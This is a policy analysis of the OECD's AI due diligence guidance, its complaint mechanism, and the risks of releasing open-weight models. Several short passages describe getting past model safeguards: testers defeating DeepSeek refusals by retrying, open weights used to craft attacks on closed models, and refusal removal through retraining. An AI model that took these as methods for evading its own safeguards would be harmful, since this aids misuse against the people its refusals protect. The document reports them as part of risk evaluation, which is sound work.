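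For this to work, the answers have to be specific. "We employ phased launches" would not help anyone draft a rule. A useful answer would give the number of stages, the tests between them and the results that would stop the next stage. Version 2.0 includes questions about some of this. A developer that answers in full will give its peers something to copy and its critics a specific promise to check at its next launch.

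## Due diligence guidance and complaints against companies

A developer whose conduct contradicts its Hiroshima report risks being removed from a web page. The OECD's standards on responsible business are voluntary too, but anyone who thinks a company has ignored them can complain to a government office, which may publish a finding against the company. In February 2026, the OECD published guidance on applying these standards to AI. The guidance includes some of the OECD's most direct advice on when to stop a release, although developers still judge for themselves whether they have reached that point.

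### The Guidelines and their extension to technology

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies that do business in more than one country. Governments first adopted the Guidelines in June 1976. The 11 chapters now cover subjects such as human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer interests and tax. Companies do not have to follow the Guidelines, but each government that adheres to them must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and hears complaints about companies. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), 52 countries have one. When the offices began in 1984, they only promoted the Guidelines. They have handled complaints since 2000.

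The Guidelines' main recommendation to companies is due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks, discloses and remedies harm linked to its business. The process covers harm to people, society and the environment, not the company's own losses. A company doing due diligence on a chatbot would check whether it could encourage somebody to hurt themselves, whereas an ordinary business review might estimate the cost of a lawsuit.

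Governments revised the Guidelines in 2023 and extended due diligence to technology. Companies should now examine the harm that their new technology does or could do, and those that develop it should try to anticipate problems. These expectations cover selling and licensing AI systems as well as building them, so a developer's responsibility continues after release.

An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society then worked on guidance for AI. Government delegates on two OECD committees approved the text on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it at the AI Impact Summit in India the following month. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the Australian National Contact Point (AusNCP) calls it the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available, though promoting such texts is part of that office's job.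 The guidance has less authority than the Guidelines. The OECD says it is meant to help companies carry out the Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles.

### Three groups of companies and six steps

In the guidance, the OECD (2026) sorts companies by what they do:

- Suppliers of AI inputs provide data, code, computing power, chips or money.
- Companies in the AI system lifecycle design, build, test, release or operate AI systems.
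- Users of AI systems, such as banks and manufacturers, apply them in their own business.

One company can belong to all three groups. Google, for example, designs chips, develops models and uses AI in its own offices. A company that posts a model's weights belongs to the lifecycle group, because the OECD counts distribution through any channel, including open-source release. A company that adapts someone else's model for its own purposes may also belong to that group.

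All of these companies should go through the same six steps. A company (1) builds responsible conduct into its policies and management, (2) identifies and assesses the harm it does or might do, (3) stops, prevents or reduces that harm, (4) tracks whether its measures work, (5) communicates what it has done, and (6) helps put right any harm it has caused or contributed to. The steps overlap, and a company repeats them for as long as it is in business.

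For each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks so that companies can reuse work they have already done. The list for Step 2 includes parts of the Hiroshima code and the EU AI Act, but the list for Step 6 includes neither. A developer could therefore follow the Hiroshima code closely and still have no plan for compensating people its model harmed.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

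How much a company should do about a harm depends on its involvement. The OECD illustrates this with examples of invented companies, which the table summarises.

| Company's part in the harm | OECD's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer trains a model on its subscribers' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks the data | Stop, and remedy the harm |
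| It contributes to the harm | A company sells software for monitoring workers, with too few safeguards, to an employer with a record of union-busting | Stop its contribution, remedy its share and press the employer to change |
| It is directly linked to the harm | The developer of a skin cancer detector buys images from a firm whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures | Press the firm to prevent and remedy the harm |

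A contribution has to be substantial. In a variation on the second example, a university obtains the same monitoring software for a productivity study and then secretly uses it on its own staff. The OECD considers that the software company has not contributed to this harm, because the university's stated purpose was harmless and nothing suggested it was a risky customer.

By the same reasoning, if a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the criminal causes the harm. Whether the developer contributed depends on how foreseeable the misuse was and how good the developer's safeguards were. A developer whose own tests revealed the danger can hardly claim the misuse was unforeseeable. A developer that skips the tests is also at fault, because it has neglected Step 2 of the guidance.

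A company's involvement in a harm can also change. If the developer of the cancer detector keeps buying images and does nothing for the workers, its link to the harm may become a contribution. The same could happen if a language model's developer learns that fraudsters favour its product and does not change it.

### What Step 3 suggests before, at and after release

The advice on release is in Step 3, mostly under the heading "Responsible deployment". The OECD uses "deployment" to mean making a system available for use, which this report calls release. Under the EU's AI Act, however, a hospital that uses a chatbot is a "deployer", whereas the OECD would call it a user.

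Some of the advice applies long before a launch. A company that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could first train a smaller or weaker one. Companies should secure the model's weights, watch for insider threats and carry out red-teaming where the risk warrants it. They should ask people the system may affect for their views on its design.

The OECD also calls a clear response plan "an essential element" of preventing risks at deployment. Before launch, the company identifies which events would require it to correct or restrict the model and which signals would reveal them. It names a response team that includes lawyers, security staff, developers and outside experts, and decides which responses software will trigger automatically and which need a person. The plan could also define how binding its protocols are. This may be the most important item, because executives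 can overrule a non-binding plan when it is needed. The OECD asks companies to decide this but does not recommend how binding the protocols should be.

The OECD advises companies to consider releasing a system gradually, "as evidence about risks emerges". It cites a 2023 paper in which the AI researcher Irene Solaiman ranks forms of release from fully closed to fully downloadable. The OECD notes that every level has its own risks and trade-offs. It suggests limiting how many outputs a user can generate, filtering out dangerous requests, writing safe answers to certain questions in advance, and using detectors for AI-generated content. A developer can also check who its customers are and reserve some capabilities for those it trusts. Most of these tools do not work for open-weight models, and the OECD acknowledges that licences for such models may also be hard to enforce.

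After release, the company should monitor the system, support outside researchers who study it, let users report problems, and use what it learns to retrain the model. It can respond to misuse by refusing certain users, removing features, prohibiting some applications, or withdrawing the system temporarily or permanently.

The OECD's advice on suspension is stricter than its other advice. A suspended model should be tested extensively before it returns, ideally with outsiders involved, and there should be "a high bar" for bringing back a model that is demonstrably capable of doing harm. If no fix is good enough, the company should look for an alternative, such as retiring the model or working with governments and other companies on an industry-wide response. The OECD sets no equivalent bar for a first release. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability the week before launch therefore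 gets vaguer advice than one that discovers it the week after, although it is better to act before launch.

### Whether the OECD ever advises against release

The OECD writes that where significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, "it is important to cease development and deployment of the AI system" until the company can manage the risks sufficiently. Unlike the advice on gradual release, this sentence does not begin with "consider". It also covers development, so a company should not continue training the model in the meantime.

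The guidance also covers countries whose laws conflict with international standards on responsible business. It says companies should consider leaving, or not entering, any country where they cannot respect human rights. A developer might therefore release a model in Norway but not in a country whose police would use it to find dissidents.

The word "imminent" suits a model that strangers are already using to produce sexual images of real people, but it suits a small chance of a catastrophe much less well. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping somebody start an epidemic. Few people would call that harm imminent, yet it might be the best reason to hold the model back. The OECD deals with such cases under Step 2, where a company ranks risks by severity as well as likelihood. If one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but mild, the company should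 monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. The company decides how to rank the risks and when a risk is sufficiently managed.

The sentence also appears among what the OECD calls practical examples, which are "not meant to represent an exhaustive check list" and will not suit every situation. A developer could cite that caveat to justify going ahead. Its critics could reply that the caveat does not apply to the main text of Step 3, under which companies should cease activities that cause or contribute to harm. The critics have the better argument where harm has already begun. Before a launch, when all harm is still potential, companies following the main text need only plan to prevent and reduce it.

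Other companies can press a developer to delay a release. The OECD encourages investors to raise concerns with the companies they fund and, if this fails, to consider voting against board members or selling their stake. Customers can write conditions into their contracts. But the OECD concedes that customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave a developer, because so few companies develop general-purpose AI. A customer's threat to leave is therefore hard to believe. Early investors probably have more influence, because they help to shape a project.

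### One release through all six steps

Suppose a Canadian company plans to release a new language model in three weeks, through a chatbot and a paid interface. Its testers find that people with no hacking experience can use the model to break into a replica of a small hospital's network. The model refuses most such requests, but one attempt in five gets past the refusals.

Step 1 should begin months before a company decides whether to release a model. The OECD advises companies to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate, make senior managers responsible for due diligence on AI and give staff a way to raise complaints. A company might decide in advance, for example, that it will not release a model that lets novices attack a hospital. Otherwise, its managers will have to choose a threshold while the sales team is waiting for the launch.

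In Step 2 the company assesses how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. An attack could delay treatment and kill patients, many hospitals run similar software, and deaths are irreversible. An attack is also fairly likely, since criminals already attack hospitals for ransom. The hospital risk comes first because the other problems the testers have found, such as wrong answers about income tax, will be more common but do less damage. The company should consult experts, such as hospital security staff. It should also consider its own part in any attack. The hackers would cause the harm, but the company would probably contribute to it if it released the model as it is, because its tests had shown what could happen.

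Under Step 3, the company could retrain the model, add a filter, or offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, perhaps starting with hospitals' own security teams. It could also postpone or cancel the launch. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate from one attempt in five to one in 500. Managers might still disagree about whether the risk is under control, because a patient attacker can easily make 500 attempts and the OECD gives no acceptable rate. If the company goes ahead, its response plan might allow the engineer on duty to switch off the model's ability to run code as soon as a hospital reports an attack.

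Step 4 begins once people are using the model. The company measures how often real users get past the filter, compares the result with its laboratory tests and looks for dangers it missed. It might also pay an outside auditor to check whether the response plan works.

For Step 5, the company publishes the risk it found, how it ranked that risk, what it did about it and how well those measures are working. A system card could contain most of this. The OECD allows companies to take security and commercial confidentiality into account, so the company need not publish the prompts that defeated its filter. It could also use this allowance as an excuse to leave out an embarrassing failure rate.

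Step 6 applies if someone uses the model to attack a hospital and the company contributed to the harm. The company should then restore the victims, as far as possible, to the position they would have been in without that harm. It might pay for the hospital's recovery, compensate patients, apologise and withdraw the feature the hackers used. The company may well reply that the hackers could have managed without its model, and the hospital will struggle to prove otherwise because the company holds the records of what the hackers typed.

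Two careful companies could complete all six steps and reach opposite decisions about the launch. But both would have had to rank the danger, record their reasons and consider potential victims in advance, and outsiders could later use those reasons against them.

### How a complaint works

Any individual or organisation from any country can file a complaint, which the OECD calls a "specific instance", with the National Contact Point of a country that the company operates in or from. The complaint can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. Complainants cannot be anonymous, but they can ask the contact point to keep their identity confidential, according to Accountability Console's *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines*.

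If several countries are involved, their offices first agree which will lead. The lead office then makes an initial assessment of whether the issues merit further examination. The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2026) of a complaint by the climate charity Possible against Virgin Atlantic states that this stage does not determine whether a company has acted consistently with the Guidelines. If the office accepts the complaint, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It ends the case with a public final statement, which may include recommendations, and should later follow up on them where relevant.

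The process is meant to be consensual. A company can refuse to take part, and the office cannot fine it or order it to withdraw a product. The office can still examine the complaint and publish recommendations, and some offices also determine whether the company observed the Guidelines. About one office in six reports companies' conduct in these cases to the officials who decide on government support, such as export credits and trade advocacy. This could matter to an engineering firm that needs a state guarantee to build a dam abroad, but a large AI developer that sells subscriptions online has less to lose, apart from its reputation.

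### What complaints achieve

Contact Points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of the 2025 complaints.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 52 | 56 |
| Accepted after initial assessment | 58% | 54% |
| Accepted cases that went to mediation | 32% | 40% |
| Mediated cases that ended in agreement | 57% | 25% |
| Cases without agreement in which the main reason was the company's refusal of mediation | 59% | 39% |
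| Cases without agreement that ended in a determination | 12% | 30% |
| Average length of a concluded case | 35 months | 29 months |

Companies have become more willing to attend mediation but less likely to settle there. The offices facilitated seven agreements in 2025, but judging by the percentages, only about three could have come from mediation. All seven determinations that year went against the company.

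Among the complaints closed in 2025, Contact Points had accepted 86% of those from non-governmental organisations, 63% of those from trade unions and 39% of those from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals may find it hard to build a viable case and may misunderstand what Contact Points can do. Contact Points have asked for training in handling AI-generated complaints.

Published recommendations do not always lead to change. The offices reported following up on six cases in 2025, fewer than the 16 for which they had planned follow-up the year before. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two cases and none in another two, and the office drew no conclusion in the remaining two. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* describes a 2015 review of 250 complaints. In the vast majority of those that the offices accepted, the complaint did not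 end the misconduct, bring victims a remedy or change the company's behaviour.

Pressure can still work, but slowly. In January 2022 the British office found that Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar, had breached the Guidelines when it readmitted a Thai company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. Three years later, Bonsucro and the three NGOs that had complained resumed talks and reached an agreement, almost six years after the complaint.

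AI developers release models much faster than complaints are resolved. The average complaint takes 29 months, about twice the Guidelines' indicative timeline, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time an office published its view of a release, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. A finding could still influence how the company handles later releases, which may be the most a complainant can hope for.

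Staffing is one cause of delay. The average office has fewer than two full-time staff, and more than a third have one or none. The American office has between two and three, and it received 16% of all complaints filed between 2023 and 2025, more than any other office. It would probably lead on a complaint about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because their headquarters are in the United States.

### Complaints about AI

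None of the cases that the OECD describes in its report on 2025 concerns a decision to release an AI model. The closest is about software that manages workers.

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers complained to the Dutch National Contact Point about Uber. The alliance alleged that Uber had failed to carry out adequate due diligence on drivers' health and safety, their earnings and hours, and its practice of blocking or deactivating their accounts. It also alleged that Uber had not properly monitored how the COVID-19 pandemic affected drivers. The National Contact Point offered mediation, but the two sides could not agree on the terms.

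The Dutch office published its final statement in May 2025, more than four years after the complaint. It found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways. The company had not met its due diligence obligations on earnings, because there was a significant risk that drivers received less than a living wage. Its deactivations fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and drivers' ability to challenge decisions, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decision-making and the allegations of racial bias. Uber had not sufficiently involved drivers and their representatives in decisions that affected them. The office made recommendations, including on a living wage, and planned to follow up after a year.

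The case shows that a Contact Point can judge how a company uses an automated system without determining exactly how the software works. The Dutch office could criticise Uber because drivers had no adequate way to challenge a deactivation. An office could similarly ask whether a model's developer had a response plan or had consulted the people at risk, even if its staff could not repeat the developer's safety tests.

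A Norwegian case is less obviously about AI but more relevant to releasing models. Telenor, a telecommunications company, decided to sell its Myanmar subsidiary to a Lebanese investment group. In July 2021 SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, complained on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. In December 2025 the Norwegian office found that Telenor had not done enough continuing due diligence on human rights. It recommended that the company keep working towards a scheme to support people in Myanmar whose digital footprint puts them at risk. Selling the business did not exempt Telenor from criticism. A complainant could make a similar argument against a developer that posts a model's weights, although anonymous downloaders are much harder to investigate in advance than a single buyer.

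Chinese developers can also face complaints under the Guidelines, even though they cannot join the Hiroshima reporting framework. Two members of the French parliament filed a complaint against the Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer Shein, and in September 2025 the French office determined that the company had failed to observe several provisions of the Guidelines. Shein disputed the analysis. Neither China nor Singapore adheres to the Guidelines, but Shein sells clothes in France. A complaint against DeepSeek or Alibaba would likewise need a sufficient connection to a country that does adhere.

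Contact Points are likely to receive more AI cases. In 2025 they received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI companies, and the sector's share of complaints was nearly double its historical average. The OECD expects that the Contact Points' role in AI cases may continue to evolve now that the guidance exists. The guidance is meant partly to help them decide whether a company has met the Guidelines.

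If the hospital in the earlier example complained, it could therefore use the developer's published test results to argue that the attack was foreseeable, and Step 3 to argue that a gradual release would have been responsible. In principle, somebody could complain before the launch, because the Guidelines also cover potential harm. But outsiders seldom know enough by then, because they usually learn what a developer's tests found from the system card, which tends to come out with the model or later.

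### Whether the guidance should name more harms

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that helps people use the complaint system, spent two years pressing for a strong text and was disappointed. It objects that the OECD "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". It wanted a list, with detailed examples, of harms to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also criticises the OECD for not warning that repressive governments may misuse the AI they buy, and for implying rather than stating that other AI standards neglect consultation and remedy.

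The criticism is partly right. The OECD mentions many harms, including sexual blackmail with fake images, chatbots that recommend self-harm, data centres that drain scarce water, and help with chemical and biological weapons. But most of them appear in boxes and tables that illustrate something else, such as how to rank risks. The OECD gives developers no list of dangers to test for before releasing a language model, whereas the G7 included one in the Hiroshima code.

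The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this keeps the text from going out of date. It refers companies to other frameworks for more detail on risks. There is a reasonable case for this approach. A list of risks drawn up in 2022 would probably have missed AI agents that make purchases, and companies tend to treat a list as complete even when told it is not. The guidance also has to serve chipmakers, model developers and banks, whose risks have little in common, and small firms, from which the OECD expects less than from large ones.

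These arguments only justify keeping the list open-ended. The OECD could still have named the dangers best known in 2026 and told companies to look for others. This would have helped complainants most. If the OECD had listed attacks on hospitals as a danger of language models, a developer could hardly tell a Contact Point that nobody could have expected one. Without a list, the complainant first has to show that such an attack was foreseeable.

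An online tool may fill some of the gaps in the guidance. AusNCP reported that the OECD planned to launch the tool in mid-2026 and update it as research develops. It would help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. OECD Watch expects it to include worked examples for particular risks and types of company, and plans to press the OECD to start with the most important ones. In the meantime, OECD Watch advises civil society groups to cite the guidance in their complaints, despite its gaps.

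## How the OECD assesses the release of open-weight models

A company that follows the due diligence guidance should restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot do so once people have downloaded the weights. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, addresses this problem by advising developers to estimate how much releasing a model's weights would add to existing risks and benefits. It does not set a level of risk at which they should keep the weights private. GPAI's members approved the paper for publication in June 2025, 19 months after government delegates discussed an outline.

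### Why the OECD avoids the term "open source"

The term "open source" comes from software, where an open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, for any purpose. The OECD considers "open-source AI" misleading because a language model has at least two sets of source code, as well as parts that are not code, such as its weights. Training code produces the model, and inference code runs it. Licences for source code do not directly apply to the weights. Some developers, such as Meta with Llama 2, nevertheless call a model open source because anyone can download its weights, even if the licence forbids certain uses.

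A developer can publish each part of a model separately. The OECD reproduces a list of 17 components from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. They include training data, test results and technical documentation as well as code and weights, and some let outsiders do much more than others. Someone with the weights and a description of the model's architecture can run the model, because they can write the missing inference code or ask a chatbot to write it. They can also retrain the model. Someone with only the code would have to repeat the training, and few organisations have enough data and computing power to do that. Training data and test results mostly help people check the developer's claims and look for errors or biases. The OECD treats openness as a spectrum, from private models to those like GPT-J, whose developers published the code, weights and documentation.

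Licences determine what people may legally do with these parts. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT allows almost any use, including commercial use. A "copyleft" licence requires anyone who shares a modified version to use the same or similar terms. Other licences ban particular uses. The OECD expects permissive licences to speed up innovation but offer less protection against misuse. Even a strict licence does little to stop someone willing to break it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a report that Chinese researchers had adapted one of Meta's models for military use, which its licence prohibited.

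The OECD left detailed questions of licensing out of its paper. In May 2026, digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels that take licences into account. "Weights Available AI" has a licence that restricts how people may use the weights, whereas "Open Weights AI" has an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and at least a detailed description of the training data, and the most open label requires all the data. The OECD would call a model with any of these labels open-weight. The G7's labels help a company work out whether it may sell a product based on a model. The OECD's broader term is better for judging misuse, since a criminal can download the weights whatever the licence.

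### How common and how capable open models are

About 55% of the generative models on the market in April 2025 had open weights, according to the OECD. The figure comes from AIKoD, an experimental database of models that the OECD finds on the pricing pages of cloud companies, which sell access to models running on their servers. By May 2025 the database covered 51 of these companies in 11 countries. The OECD counts a model as open-weight if the developer labels it that way, if people can download it from sites such as Hugging Face, or if a cloud company other than the developer sells access to it without a known partnership. Staff check difficult cases by hand, such as Anthropic's models, which Amazon and Google sell under agreements although the weights are private.

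The 55% is a share of the models on offer, so a model that hardly anyone rents counts as much as one with millions of users. The database excludes the many retrained versions that other people publish, and the OECD warns that it may miss providers in China. The OECD has since published new counts of the whole market but no new open-weight share. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of text models on offer rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026.

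The most capable open models matter more to an assessment of danger than the number of open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, in its collection of findings *Open-weight models*, puts the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026.

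The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open models that summer, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to what the models can do.

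Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In October 2026, Meta and the American start-up Reflection announced new open models. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), without these two, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. Many of the developers for whom the OECD's advice matters most therefore cannot join the Hiroshima reporting framework.

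### Benefits and risks, and the evidence for them

The OECD lists 11 benefits of releasing weights. Independent experts can test a model and check whether it performs as well as its developer claims. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Programmers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and safety researchers can study its internal workings, which a paid interface hides. The OECD cautions that many people lack the computing power, data or skills to benefit. It describes most of the benefits as things that openness "can" or "could" do, and does not estimate their size.

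Its evidence on risks is more uneven. The OECD does not formally grade the risks, so the last column of the table follows its wording.

| Risk | What the OECD reports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Such images increased significantly after the weights of image generators like Stable Diffusion came out | Well evidenced |
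| Attacks on other models | Researchers used open weights to devise text that also defeats closed models' safeguards | Demonstrated |
| Exposure of copyrighted or private training material | Researchers have extracted memorised text, to varying extents | Demonstrated |
| Cyberattacks | Small models can help with phishing and routine programming, but weights also help defenders | Mixed |
| Unpredictable AI agents | Released models could gain access to many more tools | A possibility |
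| Biological or chemical weapons | Some experts warn of misuse | "Speculative" and inconclusive |

The evidence on cyberattacks has become stronger since the OECD wrote this. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could exploit the delay between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. The model turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that a criminal group can change tactics within a week but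 a hospital cannot. His point is strongest where defenders are short of staff, as many hospitals are.

### Working out marginal risk

The OECD recommends judging a release partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. The developer first chooses a baseline to compare the release with. In this baseline, people might have only search engines and textbooks, or they might also have closed models or open-weight models already in circulation.

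The developer then estimates how much more harm people could do if they had the new weights as well. It should test a version that it has retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests, because hostile users will retrain the model too. It also estimates the additional benefits against the same baseline. The OECD suggests looking for other ways to obtain those benefits or reduce the risk. For example, supervised access might give researchers most of what they need without letting the public download the weights.

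Suppose a company wants to post the weights of a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The table gives invented estimates for one country, in millions of euros a year.

| Models that people can use | Losses from break-ins | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | 110 | 60 |
| Closed models and the best existing open model | 135 | 75 |
| The same models plus the new open model | 141 | 85 |

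The choice of baseline alone can change whether the company should release the new model. If the baseline includes the existing open model, the release adds €6 million in losses and €10 million in value, so the company should go ahead. If the baseline includes only closed models, open models add €31 million in losses and €25 million in value, so it should not.

The right baseline depends on the decision. The existing open model will stay in circulation whatever the company does, so including it in the baseline gives the true effect of this one release. A government deciding whether to allow open release in general should use closed models as its baseline. The new company's calculation leaves out most of the harm in the example, because that harm comes from the earlier open model, which added €25 million in losses and €15 million in value.

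A fair baseline for marginal risk would be what people can do with a closed model despite its safeguards. *AI openness*, a post on the OECD's website about the primer, suggests that marginal risk may be relatively small if closed commercial systems already offer the same capabilities widely. That is too generous to open release. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban customers, so criminals may find it hard to use everything the model can do. By contrast, safeguards hardly hindered AISI when it tested open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying a few more times.

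### How each release raises the baseline for the next

The OECD concedes that marginal comparisons can have a "boiling frog" effect, in which developers tolerate more and more overall risk because they compare each new model with an increasingly dangerous set of existing models.

To continue the example, suppose every developer follows the rule that it may post a model's weights if doing so adds no more than €10 million a year to losses. Five models are released one after another, starting with the one above.

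| Release | Added losses | Added value | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 141 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 148 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 156 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 165 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 175 |

Each of the five models passes, but together they add €40 million a year to losses. This is four times the limit for a single model, so a single release that caused the same increase would have failed.

If the developers had weighed benefits too, they would have stopped after the second model. From the third onwards, each model adds more losses than value, because users who already have a good open model gain less from a slightly better one. But weighing benefits does not always limit total losses, which could rise indefinitely if each new model were valuable enough. A government might reasonably refuse to accept this, especially if patients could die and the people who gained were not the ones at risk.

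OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks and tested the result. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and posted the weights. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The article calls OpenAI's standard "a moving target". If a careless developer releases a model without testing it, that model becomes part of the baseline for other developers.

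The OECD proposes a "more holistic and adaptive risk framework" but does not explain what it would contain. Governments could keep one baseline fixed for several years or set a limit on total risk. If the baseline in the example were fixed at closed models only, even the first of the five models would fail. Its developer could fairly object that withholding it would prevent only €6 million of the €31 million in losses, since the earlier open model would still be available. A fixed baseline works much better if governments adopt it before the first dangerous release.

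### What the OECD's 2026 paper leaves out

The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness* followed in May 2026, at the request of France, which held the G7 presidency that year. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper finds that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, often at a much lower price. UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary, adds that closed models are cheaper for small workloads because they are easy to set up, while large users can save money by running open models themselves.

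The OECD also found a positive, statistically significant relationship between open-source AI activity and economic growth in 33 countries. It measured this activity by contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This correlation is weak evidence for releasing the weights of powerful models. Growing economies may attract more programmers, so growth could be causing the activity rather than the reverse. Much of the code on GitHub is also unrelated to releasing model weights.

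The paper leaves the risks of openness to future research. G7 digital ministers used it at their meeting in Paris on 29 May. Their statement cites the paper for positive economic effects, "including on Gross Domestic Product", and mentions security and dual-use concerns. Like the paper, the statement leaves detailed work on risks for later, and it attributes those risks to "AI that is not fully open". This attribution is odd, because publishing the training data and code as well as the weights does nothing to stop misuse, and Özcan and colleagues argue that it can make misuse easier.

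Ministers therefore have a study of growth and a list of dangers without estimates, so they cannot do the calculation that the OECD recommended in 2025, which requires estimates of both benefits and risks. The 90% figure describes a risk as well as a benefit, because attackers get the same performance as everyone else. It was reasonable for the OECD to write a paper about benefits alone, since it was open about the scope and had already written about risks. But the primer's market data stop in April 2025, and the evidence on cyberattacks has changed a great deal since then. The French government also had an interest in the subject it chose, because Mistral is based in France. A companion study of the harms would give other governments a fairer basis for policy.

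### Tiered release and the case for openness

*Beyond the Binary*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. If no form of open release were safe, the developer would keep the weights private.

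This approach avoids the boiling frog problem, provided that the thresholds stay fixed. Each model would have to be safe enough in its own right, so a developer could not justify a release by pointing to a dangerous model that someone else had already released. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for government institutes such as AISI to develop with experts on weapons and infrastructure, but they acknowledge that those institutes have different priorities. The scheme would also do little about developers in countries that did not adopt it.

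Another weakness of the tier for approved researchers is that the weights may leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. Health databases can leak too, but anyone who can run a leaked model can use its abilities. The think tank's researchers hope that developers will eventually build models that resist harmful retraining, or make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They describe these techniques as promising but early-stage. Until the techniques work, letting researchers use a model in a sandbox is safer than sending them copies.

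Advocates of open release emphasise ownership. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla argues that these people could not have rented such tools from a large company. The Tony Blair Institute argues that countries other than the United States and China can gain most by adapting AI to their own industries and public services, for which they need open models and software.

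These are good arguments for openness, but they hardly conflict with tiered release. A cassava model does not help anyone attack a hospital, so it would remain free to download. The disagreement is about the few most capable models. Advocates of openness can argue that closing these would leave a handful of companies in control of an important technology. Özcan and colleagues accept that strict tiers might deprive most of the world of some models. Governments could reduce this loss by paying for supervised access, but a foreign company or government could still cut users off. Whether that is worse than the misuse depends on the model, so a general preference for or against openness cannot settle it.

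### What advice is worth after the weights are out

The OECD considers it infeasible to fully recall a model once its weights are public. Developers who build on the model may not install a corrected version because they lack the skills or want to keep a feature that the correction removes. Advice to monitor and repair a model therefore helps mainly with users who mean no harm. A hospital that runs the model will probably install a fix if the model's developer publishes one and explains the danger clearly, but a criminal can keep using the old copy.

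A developer can still limit casual misuse by asking download sites to remove the old files and cloud companies to stop offering the model. The second request could reach many customers, since everyone who uses an open model through a cloud company depends on that company's servers. Neither request affects private copies. The permanence that makes a release dangerous is also one of its attractions because, as AISI points out, no provider can change or retire an open model that a business relies on.

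AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model shows a new ability to break into networks, defenders have perhaps four to seven months to fix their systems before an open model can do the same. This is a short time for a hospital with old software, so governments should warn and advise potential victims when the closed model appears.

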